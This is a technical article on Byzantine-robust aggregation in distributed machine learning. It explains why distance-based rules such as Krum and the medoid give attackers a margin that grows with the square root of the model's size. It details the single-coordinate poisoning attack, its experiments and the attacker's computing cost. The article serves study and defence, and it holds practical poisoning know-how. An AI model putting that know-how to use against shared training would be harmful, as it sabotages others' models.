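# Dimensional leeway of Byzantine attackers and the Bulyan aggregation rule

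## Distributed training with workers that may lie

Byzantine-robust distributed learning is the study of how to train one machine-learning model on many computers when some of them may send wrong results. A central server holds the model. The other computers, called workers, each calculate how the model's parameters should change, and the server merges their answers into a single update. The name comes from the Byzantine generals problem, a 1982 puzzle by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about commanders who must agree on a plan while some of them are traitors. A Byzantine worker may send anything, but it need not be malicious. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) lists software bugs, network delays and biased local data as causes, alongside deliberate attackers.

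The result therefore depends heavily on the aggregation rule, the function the server uses to combine the workers' answers. The obvious rule, averaging, fails if even one worker is bad. Krum, from 2017, was the first rule to come with a proof of resilience. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) showed that Krum and similar rules leave an attacker more leeway than their proofs suggest, and introduced Bulyan in response.

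### One round of training

A model is a vector x of d numbers, its parameters. For the small digit classifier in the Bulyan paper, d is about 80,000; large models have billions of parameters. A cost function Q(x) measures how badly the model does on the data, and training means lowering Q. The gradient ∇Q(x) is the vector of Q's slopes, one per parameter. It points in the direction where Q rises fastest, so the server moves x in the opposite direction. Computing the exact gradient requires a pass through all the data, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random sample, called a mini-batch.

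With n workers, one round goes like this:

1. The server sends the current parameters xₜ to every worker.
2. Each honest worker i draws its own mini-batch, computes a gradient Vᵢ from it and sends Vᵢ back. A Byzantine worker sends whatever it likes.
3. The server applies its aggregation rule F and takes a step, whose size depends on the learning rate γₜ:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γₜ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ)

Even if every worker is honest, the n gradients differ because the mini-batches differ. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) models each honest gradient as the true gradient plus a random error that is zero on average. Averaging is the standard choice for F in ordinary training because independent errors partly cancel. These errors also mean that the server cannot simply throw out every gradient that differs from the rest. A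 rule has to distinguish differences caused by random error from those introduced by an attacker.

### Noise in one coordinate and in the whole vector

There are two ways to measure how much honest gradients differ, and Bulyan depends largely on the distinction between them. Below, g denotes the true gradient ∇Q(x), and E denotes the expected value over the random mini-batches.

The per-coordinate standard deviation s is the typical error in a single coordinate, so that s² = E(Vᵢ[j] − g[j])² for coordinate j. Where coordinates differ in their spread, sⱼ is the value for coordinate j. The total standard deviation σ is the typical length of the error as a whole vector: σ² = E‖Vᵢ − g‖², where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. Squared errors add up across coordinates, as in Pythagoras' theorem, so σ² = s₁² + … + s_d². If all coordinates spread equally, this comes to

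σ = s√d

If a model has four parameters and an honest gradient is off by 0.3 in each, its distance from the true gradient is √(4 × 0.09) = 0.6, twice the error in one coordinate. If the model has a million parameters and the error in each is still 0.3, the distance is 0.3 × 1,000 = 300.

The papers use σ for both quantities. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the preprint on Krum, σ is the spread in one coordinate, which is s here, and the spread of the whole vector is √d·σ. In the Bulyan paper, as here, σ is the spread of the whole vector. A formula carried from one paper to the other without conversion is off by a factor of √d.

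Larger mini-batches shrink both numbers. Averaging over b examples instead of one divides s and σ by √b.

### What the attacker can do

A single Byzantine worker has complete control over a plain average. Suppose it wants the server to apply some vector U. It adds up the gradients of the other n − 1 workers and sends

B = n·U − (sum of the others)

The average of all n vectors is then exactly U. For example, suppose three honest workers send 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 in one coordinate, and the attacker wants the average to be −5. It sends −23, and the four values average to (3 − 23)/4 = −5. The server moves that parameter in the wrong direction, five times as far as the honest average of 1.0 would have moved it. Blanchard and colleagues prove that the same trick works against every weighted sum in which all the weights are non-zero. The server could stop the attacker by giving it a weight of zero,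 but only if it knew which worker was the attacker.

Checking the workers' calculations is also impractical. The server could have many workers process the same sample and compare their answers, but each worker would then repeat the heavy computation that using many machines was meant to save.

El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) assume an adversary that controls f of the n workers, knows the data and code of the server and every worker, and sees every message. It can read the honest workers' gradients before deciding what its own workers will send. They call this adversary omniscient but not omnipotent, because it can only submit gradients through its f workers. It cannot alter the server or the honest workers, impersonate anyone, or delay messages. Its aim is to prevent training from producing a satisfactory model, meaning one about as accurate as training without Byzantine workers would have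 produced.

This threat model makes pessimistic assumptions about the attacker but rather optimistic ones about the server and the honest workers. It assumes that the server is reliable and that the honest workers all draw their samples independently from the same data. Hospitals that train a model together on their own patients violate the second assumption, because their gradients differ for reasons unrelated to sampling.

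The number f is a setting of the rule and is not measured during training. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019), in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, describe it as a contract between the rule's designer and its user, under which the guarantee holds as long as there are no more than f Byzantine workers, and the user is responsible for choosing f well.

### Four rules that replace the average

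Two colluding workers can defeat the natural rule of picking the received gradient with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. One sends a vector very far away, which shifts the average of all the vectors towards it. The other sends a vector at that shifted average, where the sum of squared distances is smallest, so the rule selects it.

**Krum** avoids this by ignoring distant vectors. Each received gradient Vᵢ gets a score, the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours:

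score(i) = Σ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖², over the n − f − 2 vectors Vⱼ closest to Vᵢ

Krum returns the gradient with the lowest score. Each score uses n − f − 2 neighbours so that the proof can bound an honest gradient's score whatever the attacker sends. An honest gradient has n − 1 others around it, so f + 1 vectors lie outside its neighbourhood. At most f of these are Byzantine, so at least one is honest, and no neighbour, Byzantine or not, can be farther away than that one.

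Krum's guarantee needs n ≥ 2f + 3. With fewer workers, a Byzantine gradient's nearest neighbours might include no honest gradient, so a low score would not show that it is close to an honest one. Even with enough workers, Krum may return a Byzantine gradient, and the proof shows only that such a gradient cannot be too far from the true gradient. A common variant, multi-Krum, averages several of the best-scoring gradients. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) report in *Byzantine Machine Learning* that practitioners clearly prefer it to Krum.

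The **medoid** is the received gradient with the smallest sum of unsquared distances to all the others. The Bulyan paper calls it GeoMed, but elsewhere that name usually means the geometric median, which is the point that minimises the same sum, whether or not a worker sent it. The medoid is easier to compute than the geometric median.

The other two rules treat each coordinate separately instead of measuring distances between whole vectors. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses both. The **coordinate-wise median** takes the middle of the n values in each coordinate. The **trimmed mean** drops the f largest and f smallest values in each coordinate and averages the remaining n − 2f. If most workers are honest, the median in each coordinate lies between two honest values, but the resulting vector may combine values from different workers and match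 none of the vectors they sent.

To illustrate the rules on a single coordinate, let n = 5 and f = 1, with honest values 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 and a Byzantine value of 9. The honest average is 1.15.

| Rule | Result | How it gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.72 | All five values count |
| Krum | 1.0 | Two nearest neighbours at distances 0.1 and 0.2, score 0.05 |
| Medoid | 1.2 | Distances to the other four add up to 8.6, the smallest sum |
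| Coordinate-wise median | 1.2 | The middle value |
| Trimmed mean | 1.23 | Average of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 |

All four handle this attack, but it is a crude one. In one dimension, a badly wrong value is always far from the others.

Real collaborations can be too small to meet these worker requirements. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested such rules on real medical collaborations of four and six hospitals. With four, Krum cannot guarantee anything against even one faulty hospital, since it would need five, and the trimmed mean becomes the median. With six, Krum can tolerate one faulty hospital but not two. The software may not warn users that the guarantee is missing, because the Krum score can be computed whenever n − f − 2 is at least 1 (*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, 2026). Four workers with f = 1 meet that condition,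 so the program returns an answer without the guarantee.

### What (α, f)-Byzantine resilience promises

Blanchard and colleagues also supplied the standard that Krum and Bulyan claim to meet. In words, a rule is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient if, whatever f Byzantine workers send, its output points on average in roughly the direction of the true gradient and does not swing much more wildly than honest gradients do. Formally, with an angle α of at least 0 and less than 90 degrees, the output F must satisfy two conditions:

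(i) ⟨E[F], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0

(ii) for r = 2, 3 and 4, E‖F‖ʳ is at most a linear combination of products E‖G‖^r₁ · … · E‖G‖^rₙ₋₁ with r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁ = r

Here G is an honest gradient and ⟨·,·⟩ is the scalar product, which is positive when two vectors are less than 90 degrees apart. The expectation is over the honest workers' mini-batches only, and the definition assumes worst-case behavior from the Byzantine workers.

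Suppose the expected output lies within a distance ρ of g, with ρ smaller than ‖g‖. Its scalar product with g is then at least ‖g‖² − ρ‖g‖, which is the right-hand side of (i) with sin α = ρ/‖g‖. Geometrically, α is the largest angle the expected output can make with g. This angle is less than 90°, so the direction opposite the expected output is still a descent direction.

For Krum, in the notation used here, the proof gives ρ = η·σ, where

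η² = 2 · ( n − f + [f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)] / (n − 2f − 2) )

The guarantee therefore holds only while η·σ < ‖g‖, meaning the true gradient must be more than η times as large as the honest noise. This condition is strict. With 39 workers and f = 9, η is about 18.3, so if the noise from a single training example were as large as the gradient, each worker would need mini-batches of at least 334 examples. Researchers have kept using the condition partly because they lack a better test. They cannot check (α, f)-resilience directly during training, because it depends on Byzantine gradients that could be anything. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) describes a bound on noise relative to gradient length as the only verifiable condition in the literature.

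Blanchard and colleagues prove that with a resilient rule, and under further assumptions about the cost function and the learning rates, the true gradient at xₜ converges to zero with probability one. Taken literally, this requires the noise to vanish too, since η·σ must stay below the gradient's length, which goes to zero. Farhadkhani and colleagues object that real training often violates this assumption. The Krum preprint also gives a weaker interpretation, in which the parameters reach a region where the gradient is no longer than about η·σ and the cost is almost flat. Theorists have since largely moved to a criterion called (f, κ)-robustness, which limits the squared distance between the rule's output and the average of the honest gradients to κ times those gradients' mean squared spread. According to Bareilles and colleagues, it implies (α, f)-resilience.

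Convergence to a point of zero gradient does not guarantee a good model. A neural network's cost function is not convex and has many such points, some of which belong to useless models. Ordinary training usually works anyway because networks tend to have many local minima of similar quality, so reaching any of them is usually enough. El Mhamdi and colleagues argue that this is no longer reassuring when an adversary can influence where training ends. Distance-based rules leave the adversary a margin that grows with √d, which it can use to steer the model towards a bad point of zero gradient without violating the convergence theorem.

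## How high dimension hides a poisoned gradient from a distance test

The √d in the attacker's margin comes from noise in the honest gradients. Small errors in many coordinates add up to a large distance, so the honest gradients of a large model lie far apart. A distance test that accepts them also has to accept a poisoned gradient at the same distance.

### The attacker's distance budget

Suppose each honest gradient is the true gradient g plus a random error. The errors are independent from worker to worker and have standard deviation s in every coordinate. Two honest gradients then differ in each coordinate by two independent errors, whose variances add up to 2s². Over all d coordinates this gives

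E‖Vᵢ − Vₖ‖² = 2ds²

Blanchard and colleagues use the same quantity in Krum's proof to bound the distance between honest gradients.

If the attacker sends g itself, only one of the two vectors is noisy, so the squared distance to an honest gradient is ds², half the squared distance between two honest gradients. A vector at the honest mean therefore scores better on a distance test than any honest gradient. The attacker does not know g exactly, but it can read the honest gradients and average them to get a close estimate.

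It can then add a shift Δ of its own choosing:

E‖g + Δ − Vᵢ‖² = ds² + ‖Δ‖²

There is no cross term because the honest errors are zero on average. The shifted vector looks no worse than an honest one as long as ds² + ‖Δ‖² is at most 2ds², which means

‖Δ‖ ≤ s√d = σ

With a million parameters and s = 1, honest gradients lie about 1,414 from each other and 1,000 from the true gradient. If an attacker shifts the true gradient by 1,000, the shift is almost perpendicular to the honest errors, so by Pythagoras' theorem the poisoned gradient also lies about 1,414 from each honest one. Colluding workers can shift it somewhat further by sending identical copies, because the zero distance between the copies improves their Krum scores.

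The distances between honest gradients also vary little. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the squared distance between two honest gradients has a relative standard deviation of √(2/d), or 0.14% for a million parameters. *FL-OA* (2026) likewise reports that the relative difference between distances shrinks as the dimension grows. The attacker can therefore predict quite precisely how far its gradient can be from the honest ones and still pass the test.

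El-Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate the attacker's leeway in three dimensions. Two honest gradients lie on a floor, slightly to the left and right of the direction towards a good model. The Byzantine gradient runs exactly between them but rises off the floor, towards a bad model. It can rise by about √3 times the honest disagreement and still pass the distance test.

The √3 comes from an equilateral triangle. If the tips of the two honest gradients are each 1 unit from their midpoint, they are 2 units apart, and a point √3 units above the midpoint is also 2 units from each. "Disagreement" here means the distance from the midpoint, not the distance between the two gradients. With m honest gradients the factor is √((m + 1)/(m − 1)), which is √3 for two and about 1.03 for thirty, so it approaches the budget of one σ derived above. The picture leaves out the factor √d because its honest gradients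 disagree in only one direction. In a real model they disagree in d directions, and the attacker can put all of that disagreement into one.

### One large shift or a million small ones

The budget limits the length of the shift but not its direction. If the attacker moves k coordinates by equal amounts, it can move each by s√(d/k). For a model with a million parameters, the following shifts all have the same length, 1,000s:

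| Coordinates moved | Shift in each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000s |
| 100 | 100s |
| 10,000 | 10s |
| 1,000,000 | 1s |

The first row shows a concentrated shift, which moves one parameter's gradient by 1,000 standard deviations, a value that honest noise would practically never produce. The figure is about 283 for the digit classifier with 80,000 parameters and about 31,600 for a model with a billion. If coordinates differ in their spread, the attacker can achieve an even larger figure by choosing one with a small spread. A shift of length σ in coordinate j is σ/sⱼ standard deviations, where sⱼ is that coordinate's standard deviation, so the first row's figure rises to about 10,000 in a coordinate with a tenth of the typical spread.

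The last row shows a shift spread across the coordinates. No single coordinate looks suspicious, since with normal noise about one in three honest values lies more than s from the mean. The small errors are unusual only in combination, because the attacker chooses the direction of each one.

In one dimension the two forms are the same, and the attacker can shift the value by only about one standard deviation. This is why a distance test works well on a single number but badly on a large model.

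### What a distance leaves out

Euclidean distance adds up the squared differences between two vectors, so it doesn't show which coordinates differ. Differences of 1, 1, 1 and 1 in four coordinates give a distance of 2, and so do differences of 2, 0, 0 and 0. Two vectors that differ a little in every coordinate can therefore be as far apart as two that differ greatly in one, which El Mhamdi and colleagues identify as the core weakness of distance-based rules.

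Distance-based rules make little use of individual coordinates, as a method for speeding them up shows. In *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning*, Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026) multiply every gradient by a random matrix that mixes all its coordinates into a much shorter vector. The server calculates distances between the short vectors, uses them to decide how much weight each worker should get, and applies the weights to the original gradients. By their formula, with 25 workers, about 64,000 numbers per gradient are enough to preserve every squared distance to within 10%, with 99% probability, whether the model has a million parameters or a billion. Krum can therefore make nearly the same decisions from vectors in which no individual parameter is recognisable. The method does not work for the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean, because they use the values of individual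 coordinates, which the mixing destroys.

The same difficulty arises in estimating the mean of contaminated data. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) begins with a pruning step that discards any point lying much more than √d from too many others (with s = 1). The step removes no honest points, but surviving bad points can still be about √d from the mean, up to a logarithmic factor. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain that a server cannot identify such points one by one, because typical honest points are just as far out. If a fraction ε of all points sits at that distance in the same direction, they move the average by about ε√d. With a million parameters and 10% bad points, that is 100 standard deviations. Averaging many accepted gradients, as multi-Krum does, therefore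 dilutes a poisoned gradient but does not make it harmless.

Poisoned gradients with errors in random directions do much less damage because the errors largely cancel. The attacker's workers have to shift their gradients in the same direction, which is easy if they collude.

Testing each coordinate separately would expose a shift of 1,000s, but the total error can still grow with the dimension. *SpectralKrum* (2025) points out that coordinate-wise rules ignore how parameters vary together, so an attacker can combine changes that are small in each coordinate and large in total. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) gives the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean a worst-case error of order √(εd), where ε is the fraction of workers the attacker controls and d is the number of parameters. The attacker can bias each coordinate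 by about √ε standard deviations, and d such errors combine to √(εd). With a fifth of the workers and a million parameters, the error is roughly 450 standard deviations, ignoring constants. The geometric median has an error of the same order.

A coordinate-wise rule thus takes away the concentrated shift but leaves the spread one. A rule based on Euclidean distance leaves both.

### Changing the norm

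The server could measure distance differently. The p-norm of a vector x is

‖x‖ₚ = (|x₁|ᵖ + … + |x_d|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The ℓp norm is ordinary Euclidean length when p = 2 and the sum of the coordinates' absolute values when p = 1. If two honest gradients differ by a similar amount in each of the d coordinates, the distance between them is about d^(1/p) times that amount. The attacker can put a distance of this order into a single coordinate.

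El Mhamdi and colleagues work this out for normally distributed noise. Let δ be the average absolute difference between two honest gradients in one coordinate, which is about 1.13s. For a rule that keeps the tightest cluster of gradients, they estimate that the attacker can shift one coordinate by at most about

((1 − 2^(−p/2)) · d)^(1/p) · δ

For p = 2, this estimate is 0.8s√d, slightly below the s√d derived above because it replaces an average of squares with the square of an average.

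A larger p leaves less room for a concentrated shift, because raising differences to a high power makes one large difference count for more than many small ones. With a million parameters and normal noise, calculating the averages exactly gives room for a shift of about 330,000s for p = 1, 1,000s for p = 2 and 55s for p = 4.

As p grows to infinity, the p-norm becomes the maximum norm, which is the largest absolute difference in any coordinate. The factor d^(1/p) tends to 1, so the large margin for shifting a single coordinate disappears. Two honest gradients with a million coordinates typically differ by about 7s in the coordinate where they differ most, so an attacker can hide a shift of only a few standard deviations in one coordinate.

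The maximum norm has the opposite weakness. It measures only the largest coordinate difference, so the attacker can change all the other coordinates without affecting the distance, as long as none of their differences becomes the largest. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore move every coordinate at once instead of just one. The true gradient differs from an honest one by about 5s in the worst coordinate, which leaves room to shift every coordinate by about 2s in the same round. The Euclidean length of that shift is 2,000s, twice what a Euclidean test would have allowed, and no choice of p prevents both this attack and the single-coordinate one.

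### Why convergence is not enough

How much harm a bounded shift can do depends on the shape of the cost function. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, compare two cost functions of a single parameter w:

F₁(w) = (w − 1)²

F₂(w) = (w² − 1)² / 4

F₁ has one valley, at w = 1. F₂ has two, at w = −1 and w = 1, with a hump between them at w = 0. Both functions have a minimum value of zero. Suppose an attacker can change the gradient the server uses by at most 0.1.

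On F₁, the attacker can stop training only where the slope is no steeper than 0.1, which is within 0.05 of the minimum, where the loss is at most 0.0025. On F₂, the slope is also small near the top of the hump. If training starts at w = 0.05, the slope is about −0.05, and the attacker can cancel it in every round. The model never moves, and its loss stays at about 0.249, roughly 100 times the worst result on F₁.

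The attacker can also reverse the slope and push w across the hump. It can then stop, because the honest gradients will move w down to −1. This does no harm here because the two valleys of F₂ are equally good. In a neural network, the valley on the other side may belong to a useless model, even though the gradient still goes to zero there, as the convergence theorem guarantees.

With more than one parameter, the attacker can also exploit saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the cost falls in some directions and rises in others. Ordinary gradient descent almost always leaves a saddle point eventually, because even a tiny displacement in a falling direction grows from round to round. Yin and colleagues show that an attacker can cancel the slope in that direction and so create a fake local minimum. They add large random perturbations to the parameters so that the model escapes and provably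 reaches an approximate local minimum of the true cost function, although that minimum may still be poor.

El Mhamdi and colleagues note that small random errors often help training escape poor local minima, and that a weak Byzantine worker can help in this way by accident. An attacker's shift is more dangerous than noise because it can point the same way in every round. With steps of constant size, independent errors of size s add up to about 100 times s over 10,000 rounds, while a constant shift of s adds up to 10,000 times s. Even the smallest shift in the table can therefore move a parameter far if the rule keeps selecting the poisoned gradient.

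The budget also becomes more dangerous late in training. The true gradient shrinks as the model approaches a flat region, but the noise need not shrink with it, so a shift of length σ can eventually exceed the gradient. Experiments in *Secure-CHG* (Che, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fit this pattern. A fifth of the clients tried to make an image classifier mistake one class for another, such as cats for dogs. Multi-Krum contained the attack for about 20 rounds, but over the next 30 its average success rate rose to 42%. Che and colleagues attribute this to all updates becoming small and similar, but shrinking every gradient by the same factor leaves Krum's ranking unchanged, so the ratio of noise to true gradient has to change as well.

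El-Mhamdi and colleagues use the term "weak Byzantine resilience" for a guarantee that training converges, but not that it converges to a good model. Their single-coordinate attack exploits this limitation.

### What the calculation assumes

The budget of σ assumes that workers' errors are independent, but the noise need not be normal or equally spread across coordinates, because only the sum of the variances matters. If workers' mini-batches overlap, they share part of their error, so the honest gradients lie closer together and the budget shrinks. Larger mini-batches shrink it too. *Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2024) explains that momentum, which averages a worker's gradients over several rounds, also leaves less room for attack by reducing the variance.

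The more fragile assumption is that all honest workers draw from the same data. Suppose instead that each client's own true gradient lies at a distance κ from the overall one, in a direction unrelated to the other clients'. The squared distance between honest gradients rises from 2σ² to 2(σ² + κ²), and the budget grows from σ to

√(σ² + κ²)

Larger mini-batches reduce σ but not κ. With σ = 3 and κ = 4, the budget is 5. Making the mini-batches a hundred times as large reduces σ to 0.3, but the budget only falls to about 4.01. The error bound of Zuo and colleagues is similarly proportional to σ² + 2κ² for a given rule and share of malicious clients.

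An attack near the centre is also harder to detect when honest clients hold different data. *SpectralKrum* warns that Krum may switch between groups of honest clients, or select an attack placed between the groups as if it were the honest consensus.

No aggregation rule can remove this part of the problem completely. A Byzantine client can behave exactly like an honest client with unusual data, and *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) concludes that every distributed algorithm therefore has some unavoidable error. This minimum error grows with the differences among honest clients and with the share of Byzantine clients. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) proves such a bound by constructing two training problems that have different best models but give the same result under a robust rule, so the server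 cannot distinguish them. High dimension is not required, since the lower bound in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) uses only two honest workers and a model with one parameter.

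## The single-coordinate attack and its effect on earlier rules

The attack that El Mhamdi and colleagues published in 2018 spends the whole distance budget on one parameter. In every round, the attacker averages the honest gradients and adds a large number to one coordinate of the result. All f Byzantine workers then send the same vector:

B = V̄ + γ·eⱼ

Here V̄ is the average of the n − f honest gradients, eⱼ is the vector with a 1 in coordinate j and 0 elsewhere, and γ is the size of the shift (distinct from the learning rate γₜ). The attacker sets γ to the largest value at which the aggregation rule still selects B. The server subtracts the update from the parameters, so a positive γ pushes parameter j down round after round, and a negative γ pushes it up.

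El Mhamdi and colleagues tried the attack on Krum, on the medoid and on a rule they call **Brute**. Brute goes through every group of n − f gradients, keeps the group whose two farthest members are closest together, and averages it. Krum and the medoid return a single gradient, so if they select B, the server applies the whole shift. With Brute, the attacker only has to get B into the group, but averaging B with the honest gradients reduces the shift.

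### How large the shift can get

An appendix to the 2018 paper estimates the limits on γ. For Brute, the limit is the tightest-cluster estimate given earlier, of order d^(1/p), or √d for ordinary distance. For Krum and the medoid, the limit has an extra factor that grows with f. These limits are rough necessary conditions for the attack to succeed, so keeping the shift within them does not guarantee success.

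The extra factor comes from the identical copies. Take Krum with the smallest number of workers it allows, n = 2f + 3, and replace every distance by its average. Each gradient's score then covers f + 1 neighbours. For a Byzantine gradient, f − 1 of these are copies of itself at distance zero, so only two honest gradients count, each at squared distance σ² + γ². An honest gradient has f + 1 honest neighbours at squared distance 2σ². The Byzantine gradient has the lower score as long as

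2(σ² + γ²) ≤ 2(f + 1)σ², which means γ ≤ √f · σ

With 18 Byzantine workers, γ can reach 4.2σ, where a lone attacker would have to stop at about σ.

The medoid lets the attacker place B even farther away, because the f Byzantine copies also raise the total distance of every honest gradient. By the same calculation, B can lie up to √2·(f + 2)/3 times σ from each honest gradient, or 9.4σ for f = 18.

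These figures assume that almost half the workers are Byzantine. In general, the limit for Krum is σ·√((n − 3)/(n − 2f − 1)). With 39 workers, it drops from 4.2σ when 18 are Byzantine to 1.1σ when only 4 are. In a model with a million parameters, 1.1σ is still about 1,100 standard deviations of the attacked coordinate. The coordinate-wise median would do far better. Even with 18 Byzantine workers out of 39, it returns the second-largest honest value in that coordinate, about 1.4 standard deviations from the mean.

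### The experiments

El Mhamdi and colleagues trained two image classifiers under attack. The digit classifier, trained on MNIST, had about 80,000 parameters. The other had about a million and sorted the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes.

In an MNIST experiment with 30 honest workers and 27 Byzantine ones, the attack stopped after epoch 50. Every worker behaved honestly from then on, but the models trained with Krum and the medoid had still not recovered 950 epochs later. An epoch here is probably a single round of training, as in other papers by the same group, rather than a full pass through the data, so 50 poisoned updates were probably enough to cause this damage.

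On CIFAR-10, with 21 honest and 18 Byzantine workers, Krum lost 33 percent in accuracy at epoch 1,000, and training with the medoid produced no useful model. Brute withstood the attack, but it was tested with only 6 honest and 5 Byzantine workers. A larger test was hardly possible, because Brute must compare 462 groups for 11 workers and about 62 billion for 39.

The table lists these results alongside the largest shift in the update that the averaged distances allow. The last figure given for each shift assumes that all coordinates have the same spread s.

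| Model and rule | Honest + Byzantine | Largest shift of the update | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Krum | 30 + 27 | 5.2σ, or 1,470s | No recovery by the end |
| MNIST, medoid | 30 + 27 | 13.6σ, or 3,860s | No recovery by the end |
| CIFAR-10, Krum | 21 + 18 | 4.2σ, or 4,240s | Lost 33 percent |
| CIFAR-10, medoid | 21 + 18 | 9.4σ, or 9,400s | Learned nothing useful |
| CIFAR-10, Brute | 6 + 5 | 0.8σ, or 830s | Held |

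On CIFAR-10, larger shifts do more damage. Having fewer workers probably doesn't explain Brute's better result. Even with 39 workers, when 18 of the 21 gradients it averages could be Byzantine, the shift would be only about 0.9σ.

Brute's resistance did not last, however. When El Mhamdi and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 runs at a higher learning rate, Brute fell too.

On MNIST, they also ran the version of the attack meant for the maximum norm, which shifts every coordinate equally:

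B = V̄ + γ·(1, 1, …, 1)

The attack direction also works against rules that use ordinary distance. Krum's limit of 4.2σ applies to the length of the whole shift, so with a million parameters and 18 Byzantine workers, the attacker can move every coordinate by about 4.2s at once.

### Convergence proofs and the failed runs

The 2018 paper presents the attack as proof that convergence is not enough. Its experiments support a slightly different conclusion, because Krum's guarantee almost certainly did not apply to them. The guarantee requires the true gradient to exceed the honest noise by a factor η, which is about 117 for 39 workers with f = 18 and about 209 for 57 workers with f = 27. With ordinary mini-batches, the ratio is far lower.

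Later measurements by the same group support this. In *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2020) trained 400 models under two newer attacks and checked Krum's condition at every step. The condition never held in 394 of the runs, and in the other six it held for at most 4 of 3,000 steps. The variance among honest workers was often at least ten times too large for the condition to hold.

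The failed runs show what happens to Krum in normal use, which is arguably more worrying, but they don't show a bad model satisfying a convergence theorem. The MNIST model may have failed to recover because it was very far from where it started, so the failure doesn't prove that it had reached a bad local minimum. Suppose the attacked parameter is the constant that a digit classifier adds to its score for the digit 7. If the attacker makes it enormous, the classifier labels every image as a 7. With the usual loss function, the honest gradient in that coordinate can never exceed 1, however wrong the classifier is, while the attacker's shift has no such limit. A parameter that moved by 100 units of gradient per round for 50 rounds would need more than 5,000 honest rounds to return at the same learning rate, unless other parameters compensated sooner.

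The weakness would remain even if Krum's condition held. With 39 workers and f = 18, the largest shift would then be at most 3.6% of the length of the true gradient. But in a model with a million parameters, a typical coordinate of the true gradient is only a thousandth of that length, so the attacker could still shift its chosen coordinate by up to about 36 times the size of a typical one.

### Learning rate and batch size

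In one round, the attack moves its parameter by the learning rate times γ. Against Krum with n = 2f + 3, this is about

γₜ · √f · s₁ · √(d/b)

where b is the mini-batch size and s₁ is the noise in one coordinate when a worker uses a single example. Halving the learning rate halves the movement. To get the same effect from larger mini-batches, the workers need four times as many examples.

This helps explain why Brute failed at the higher learning rate. On CIFAR-10, Brute lets through a shift about a fifth the size of Krum's, so a learning rate five times as high would move the parameter just as far per round. Large steps also leave the honest gradients less chance to correct the parameter's course, because the workers measure the slope again only after each step, and a single large step can carry the parameter past the slopes that would have returned it.

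A low learning rate is only a partial defence, since it slows honest training by the same factor. If the attacker's shift outweighs the honest gradients all along the path, smaller steps only delay the damage. The common practice of lowering the rate over time doesn't put a fixed limit on how far the attacker can move the model either. The convergence theorem requires the learning rates to add up to infinity so that training can reach a good model from any distance, and the same rates scale the attacker's shift.

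A falling learning rate even favours an attack at the start of training. If the rate falls as 1/t, for example, the rates of the first 50 rounds sum to 4.5 and those of the next 950 to only 3.0. Honest workers who take over after round 50 therefore have less total movement to repair the model than the attacker had to damage it.

Larger mini-batches reduce the honest noise that causes the problem, and El Mhamdi's 2019 lecture slides, *Robust Distributed Learning*, link them to greater robustness. However, they require more computation from every honest worker in every round, whether or not anyone attacks. The noise's standard deviation also falls only with the square root of the mini-batch size. Cutting a shift from 4,240 standard deviations to 42, measured in the original standard deviation, would require each worker to use mini-batches 10,000 times as large.

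### How much computing the attacker needs

A year after publishing the attack, some of its inventors argued that few attackers would have the computing power to carry it out. In *AGGREGATHOR*, a 2019 paper on a robust training system, Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues reason that an attacker must collect every honest gradient and solve a linear regression to some precision ε to find a harmful vector that still looks legitimate. They estimate that this takes at least about n·d/ε operations for n workers and d parameters. With 100 workers, a billion parameters and a precision of 10⁻⁹, that is 10²⁰ operations per step, which they call prohibitive. El-Mhamdi and colleagues repeat the calculation in their paper on fast robust learning.

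Based on this number, Damaskinos and colleagues suggest that a user could switch off Bulyan and rely on multi-Krum alone against attackers with roughly the same resources as the server.

The published attack fixes the direction in advance and leaves only γ unknown, so it doesn't need a regression in a billion dimensions. The attacker can find γ by bisection, trying a value, checking whether the rule would select B, and halving the remaining interval. The number of trials therefore grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, not with 1/ε itself, and thirty trials narrow the interval by a factor of a billion. The attacker doesn't need that much precision, because a shift 1% below the maximum does almost the same damage, and seven trials are enough for that.

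Each trial is cheap too. Changing γ alters one coordinate, so the attacker can update its distance to each honest gradient with a few operations:

‖B − Vᵢ‖² = ‖V̄ − Vᵢ‖² + 2γ(V̄[j] − Vᵢ[j]) + γ²

Most of the attacker's computation goes into calculating the distances between all pairs of honest gradients once per round. With 100 workers and a billion parameters, this takes roughly 10¹³ operations, ten million times fewer than the estimate. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, the attacker would need about a hundredth of a second instead of 28 hours. The server does the same work whenever it runs Krum, so an attacker with the server's resources can carry out the attack.

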